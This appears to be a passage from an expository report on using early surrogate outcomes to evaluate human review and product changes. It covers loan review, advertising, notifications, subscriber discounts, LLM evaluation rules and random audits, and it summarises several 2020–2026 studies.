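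When reviewers can look at only some of the cases, as in most review programmes, the early outcome must show where review helps most, as well as whether it helps. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications of type A and 1,000 of type B, and time to review 1,000. Reviewing 100 type A applications prevents three bad outcomes and removes three flags. Reviewing 100 of type B prevents two bad outcomes and removes four flags. Review improves both measures for both types, but a lender guided by flags would review only type B and prevent 20 bad outcomes. Choosing applications at random would prevent 25, and reviewing only type A would prevent 30.

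Xu and colleagues also estimated surrogate regret in Criteo's advertising records for 25 million users. The final outcome was a purchase, and one of the surrogates was a visit to the advertiser's website. They describe the regret as small, which is true in absolute terms because only 0.23% of users bought anything, but not always true relative to what advertising could achieve. With one of their models and a budget to advertise to 5% of users, choosing people by predicted effect on visits gained 421 purchases per million users. Choosing them by predicted effect on purchases would have gained about 616, so using the surrogate lost almost a third of the possible benefit. Across the models, surrogates and budgets they tried, the loss ranged from about 7% to 32% and was generally largest when the budget was smallest.

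### A signal that ranks the options backwards

A surrogate can predict individual people's later outcomes well and still favour the worst option. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied this at Thumbtack, an online marketplace whose software learns which push notification to send each user. The purchases that matter take weeks to appear, so the software learns from a faster signal.

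In a simulation with five messages, the fast signal had a correlation of 0.77 with the final outcome across individual users. Across the five messages, the correlation between the average signal and the average outcome was −1.0, because the simulation gave the worst messages the largest boost on the fast signal. Software that maximised the signal chose the worst message and did 50% worse than picking messages at random.

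Lee and colleagues also produced the failure with real data on forest types, by adjusting a classifier to give more weight to rare types. The correlation across options eventually turned clearly negative. They present this as evidence that their check catches the problem, but it did so late. At a middle setting, the correlation was still 0.21 even though the classifier was already 27% less accurate than always guessing the most common type. There is good reason to stop once the correlation turns negative, but a positive value gives little reassurance.

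At Thumbtack, the same-day signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with purchases across five messages. With only five messages, chance would produce a correlation that low about one time in 15. A later deployment used a reward chosen with the help of the check, but overall business results did not improve. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages being too similar for the choice among them to matter much. They did not run a randomized comparison of the new and old rewards, which would have been the proper test of whether the new one was better.

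The same check would work for human review. If applicants are assigned to reviewers more or less at random, a lender can compare each reviewer's early default rate with the eventual losses on the same loans. If the reviewers with the fewest early defaults have the highest losses, the lender should stop basing reviewers' pay on early defaults.

Dropping early outcomes altogether has a drawback too, because it can slow learning. In another simulation, two signals favoured the same choices, but one was available for every case and the other for only a tenth of them. Software that learned from the first was 50 percentage points ahead early on. People probably also learn faster from frequent feedback, so it makes sense to look for less harmful ways to use early outcomes.

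### Combining several early outcomes into an index

A surrogate index predicts the final outcome from several early ones. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues used one to decide which subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. For loan review, the evaluator would fit a model to old loans whose final outcomes are known, to predict loss from late payments, new debts and the borrower's characteristics, and then apply it to new loans in the reviewed and unreviewed groups. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated effect of review.

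In symbols, the index for a case with early outcomes S and characteristics X is E[Y | S, X], calculated from the old cases. It gives the right answer under three assumptions:

- **Random assignment.** Chance decides which cases get review, at least among cases with the same recorded characteristics.
- **Surrogacy.** Prentice's criterion holds for the whole set of early outcomes, among cases with the same characteristics.
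- **Comparability.** The same early outcomes and characteristics lead to the same final outcomes in the new cases as in the old ones.

Rewarding reviewers on an early outcome can make the last two assumptions false. In an example from Yang and colleagues, only devoted subscribers used to read certain articles. If a promotion gets less devoted people to read them, reading them no longer predicts staying subscribed as it did before. Similarly, a clean first year of loan payments could stop predicting later repayment once reviewers choose applicants for it.

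Adding more early outcomes to an index helps only to the extent that they pick up the harm. In the two-group example, an index built on the first-year flag alone would give an estimate of 37 bad outcomes prevented by the harmful reviewers. Suppose half of the borrowers who fail late run up card debt in the first year, compared with 2% of borrowers with good loans and no flag. Adding card debt to the index would lower the estimate to 17, which is closer to the true figure of −20 but still has the wrong sign.

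Yang and colleagues show that when an evaluator only needs to choose between actions, it is enough for the index to get the direction of the effect right for every kind of person. This is no longer enough when capacity is limited, as the review-budget example shows.

The researchers' own test of the index was encouraging. Their experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 got a cheaper rate for eight weeks. The index used six months of revenue and reading habits. A policy based on it earned $8 less per subscriber than one based on 18 months of actual revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies that maximised revenue over one to six months were not detectably better than offering no discounts. An index based on the first month alone also failed, probably because the discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

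Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from using the index. That is a generous reading of their results, since a loss of $24 over 18 months would be large compared with the $40 per subscriber they projected the policy would gain over three years. In a second experiment, they also kept some randomness in who received offers so they could keep checking and updating the policy.

### Checking the index against outcomes that have matured

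An evaluator does not always have to rely on old cases. If a programme has been enrolling people for two years, the earliest cases may already have final outcomes. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compared seven ways of estimating an effect from such data, mostly in simulations. One was a surrogate index fitted to the matured cases and applied to everyone. Another, called PPI++, also uses predictions but corrects them with the matured cases:

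estimate = effect in matured cases + λ × (predicted effect in all cases − predicted effect in matured cases)

The weight λ depends on how well the predictions match real outcomes. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and only the matured cases count.

In the harmful version of the example, suppose 2,000 loans in each group, a fifth of the total, have matured. The flag-based index predicts that review prevented about 7 bad outcomes among these, but it actually caused 4. The error is about 11 per 2,000 loans, or 57 per 10,000. Subtracting 57 from the index's estimate of 37 gives −20, the right answer. This is the average result, though, and with so few matured loans, chance could easily move the estimate by more than 100 in either direction.

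Chen's simulations show the same trade-off. When the surrogate was valid and between 5% and 20% of outcomes had matured, the index reduced the typical error by a factor of about 3 to 5.5, compared with using only matured cases. PPI++ reduced it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5. But when part of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the index's estimate left out almost exactly that part, while PPI++ stayed accurate.

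Chen finds that using the index and switching if it disagrees with PPI++ often fails when the index is unreliable. With 10,000 people and a fifth of outcomes matured, the index became unreliable once about 9% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, but the check usually missed the problem until the share reached 37%. With 100,000 people, the check usually missed the problem between 3% and 16%. In data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7% of the time. The check detected a disagreement in 11% of trials.

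PPI++ assumes that the matured cases are like the rest, which fails if the effect of review changes over time, for example because reviewers learn to meet their targets. It also needs enough bad outcomes. In a sample of 30,000 users with very few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time.

If no case in the current programme has matured, the evaluator must fit the model to an older group. Chen warns that this requires further assumptions, including that the link between early and final outcomes is stable and that the intervention has similar effects on the surrogate. A lender that has just introduced a bonus for low early default has good reason to doubt both. Chen recommends choosing PPI++ in advance as the main analysis, with the index as a secondary check, if there are enough matured cases and they are effectively a random sample.

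### The case for a few long experiments

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who agreed that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". A few such experiments are enough to test whether an existing surrogate predicts final results, but learning a new surrogate from experiments alone takes many more.

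Participants were less worried about surrogates than the theory might suggest. Most thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome they cared about. They distrusted elaborate indices because managers want to know why a number moved and lose confidence when nobody can explain it.

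These views deserve weight, but two months is short compared with a mortgage or the growth of a tumour. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. The exceptions they list closely resemble review. Facebook removed some of the ranking rules that held back clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active than other users. Someone paid according to activity at one month would have removed those rules.

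One participant described how making a surrogate a target can make it unreliable. In past experiments, activity after seven days may predict activity after 60 days. But a team that wants to raise the seven-day figure can send everyone a notification every seven days, which raises that figure without giving people a reason to stay.

Long experiments require engineers to maintain two versions of a product and keep some users on the worse one. The experiments that companies keep running are also a biased selection, because teams usually stop those with very good or very bad early results. A surrogate tested only on the experiments that continued may fail on a change that does serious harm. A company also cannot assume that a surrogate tested on one kind of change, such as notifications, will work for another.

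### When an early result is good enough to act on

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, turns trial-level association into a rule for deciding when to skip the long test. The setting is a product built on a language model. Before changing it, a company can run a quick evaluation in which another model grades the answers, or a slower experiment with real users. Schultzberg's rule adopts a change on the quick evaluation alone only if

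P(effect on users ≤ 0 | quick result) ≤ α,

where α is the risk the company will accept. It drops a change if the probability of a benefit is equally low, and sends everything else to the slower experiment. The company estimates these probabilities from past changes for which it has both results.

Even a fairly good surrogate settles few decisions. In Schultzberg's main example, the trial-level R² is 0.6 and α is 10%. If the company knows the relationship exactly, the rule adopts 14% of changes and drops 6%, and the other 80% still need the slower experiment. In 183 real tests of news headlines, the quick evaluation explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to a full test. This is a weak test of surrogates in general, because the grading model scored how informative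 a headline was, not how many people would click on it.

Estimates of the relationship can also be too weak or too strong. In Schultzberg's main example, random error in both measurements would make a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24. The estimate can be too high when both measurements come from the same people, as in the meta-analyses of late-stage cancer. One remedy, which Sigerson and colleagues describe, is to split each experiment randomly in two, then measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and the effect on the final outcome in the other.

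Once the company uses the rule, it no longer sees the final effect of changes it adopts without a full test, which creates a selective-labels problem. Schultzberg simulated a company whose changes began to score well with the grading model without helping users. The share of adopted changes that did not help rose to 31%, above the company's limit of 10%. Monitoring only the changes that went to a full test detected the problem in 1.7% of simulations. Fully testing a random 40% of the changes that the rule would have adopted detected it in 96%.

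Few hospitals or courts could use the whole rule. Even with records of 100 past changes, it exceeded its error limit in 20% of simulations, and a screening programme may change its review process only a few times in a decade. But any of them could use random audits.

### Leaving a random share of cases unreviewed

The most direct way to audit human review is to let the algorithm alone decide a small random share of cases and follow all cases to their final outcomes. Comparing the final outcomes with and without review measures the errors that review prevents, even if reviewers have changed how well the surrogate predicts those outcomes.

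Measuring the effect of review by leaving some cases unreviewed takes a lot of cases. Suppose review prevents 50 bad outcomes per 10,000 applications, and a lender leaves 5% of applications unreviewed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, the lender would need about 312,000 applications, including 15,600 unreviewed ones. About 78 of the unreviewed applications would have bad outcomes that review would have prevented, which is the human or financial harm the audit causes. Detecting the net harm of 20 per 10,000 would take nearly two million applications.

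A trial needs fewer cases if it randomizes only the overrides. The reviewer decides every case as usual, and a lottery then determines whether each override takes effect or the algorithm's recommendation stands. Suppose a reviewer overrides the algorithm in 200 of 10,000 cases, preventing 60 bad outcomes and causing 25, and 5% of the 10,000 would end badly under the algorithm alone. Comparing equal groups with and without review would take about 118,000 cases. Randomizing overrides would take about 160 to 250 overrides, or roughly 8,000 to 12,500 cases, because the comparison leaves out the cases where the reviewer and the algorithm agree.

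Under this design, reviewers may take less care if they know that a lottery can cancel their decisions. A lender must also count the good loans that overrides prevent.

The bigger objection to randomizing decisions is ethical. A radiologist who sees a likely cancer cannot leave the woman's recall to chance, and a judge may have no legal power to decide at random whether someone goes to jail. Random audits are easier to defend for small loans, or for second readings, since a first reader has already looked. A programme that reviews only some cases can also review a random share of the others without taking review away from anyone. Where even that is impossible, it can randomize whether the reviewer sees the algorithm's advice, as in Dane County, though this gives only a range for how many errors review prevents.

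### Following rejected alerts and paying reviewers later

Screening programmes can learn from rejected alerts without changing anyone's care. They can save each one, record who rejected it and why, and check cancer registries two or three years later for a tumour at the marked spot.

Recalling a random sample of women with rejected alerts would give an answer sooner, but would mean recalling more women who don't have cancer. If the Norwegian rates apply to the German alerts, a programme would have to recall about 43 to 61 women for each one who would later have an interval cancer, and further tests might not find all of those cancers. By comparison, the German programme recalled about 5.6 women for each cancer it found with AI support, after adjustment.

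Employers can also hold back part of a bonus until outcomes mature. This gives reviewers a reason to care about late failures, but at the British lender, staff turnover was so high that most examiners would have left before a two-year bonus came due. Individual results are also noisy. Each examiner saw about 180 applicants over two and a half years. If one of them made 100 loans with a true default risk of 35%, chance alone could move the recorded default rate by nine points either way. A team bonus would depend less on chance, but it would give each person less reason to try.

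Lee and colleagues point out that extra traffic lets a company detect smaller effects but does not make final outcomes arrive sooner. While it waits for those outcomes, a lender can still show reviewers the early defaults on loans they reviewed as feedback, without tying their pay to those defaults.

Final outcomes also have to be chosen well, even if a lender is willing to wait for them. A reviewer paid only to avoid losses can refuse everyone, so the bonus has to count good loans refused as well as bad loans prevented. A bonus for long-run profit would do that, but at a lender like the British one it would also reward repeat borrowing that may harm customers.
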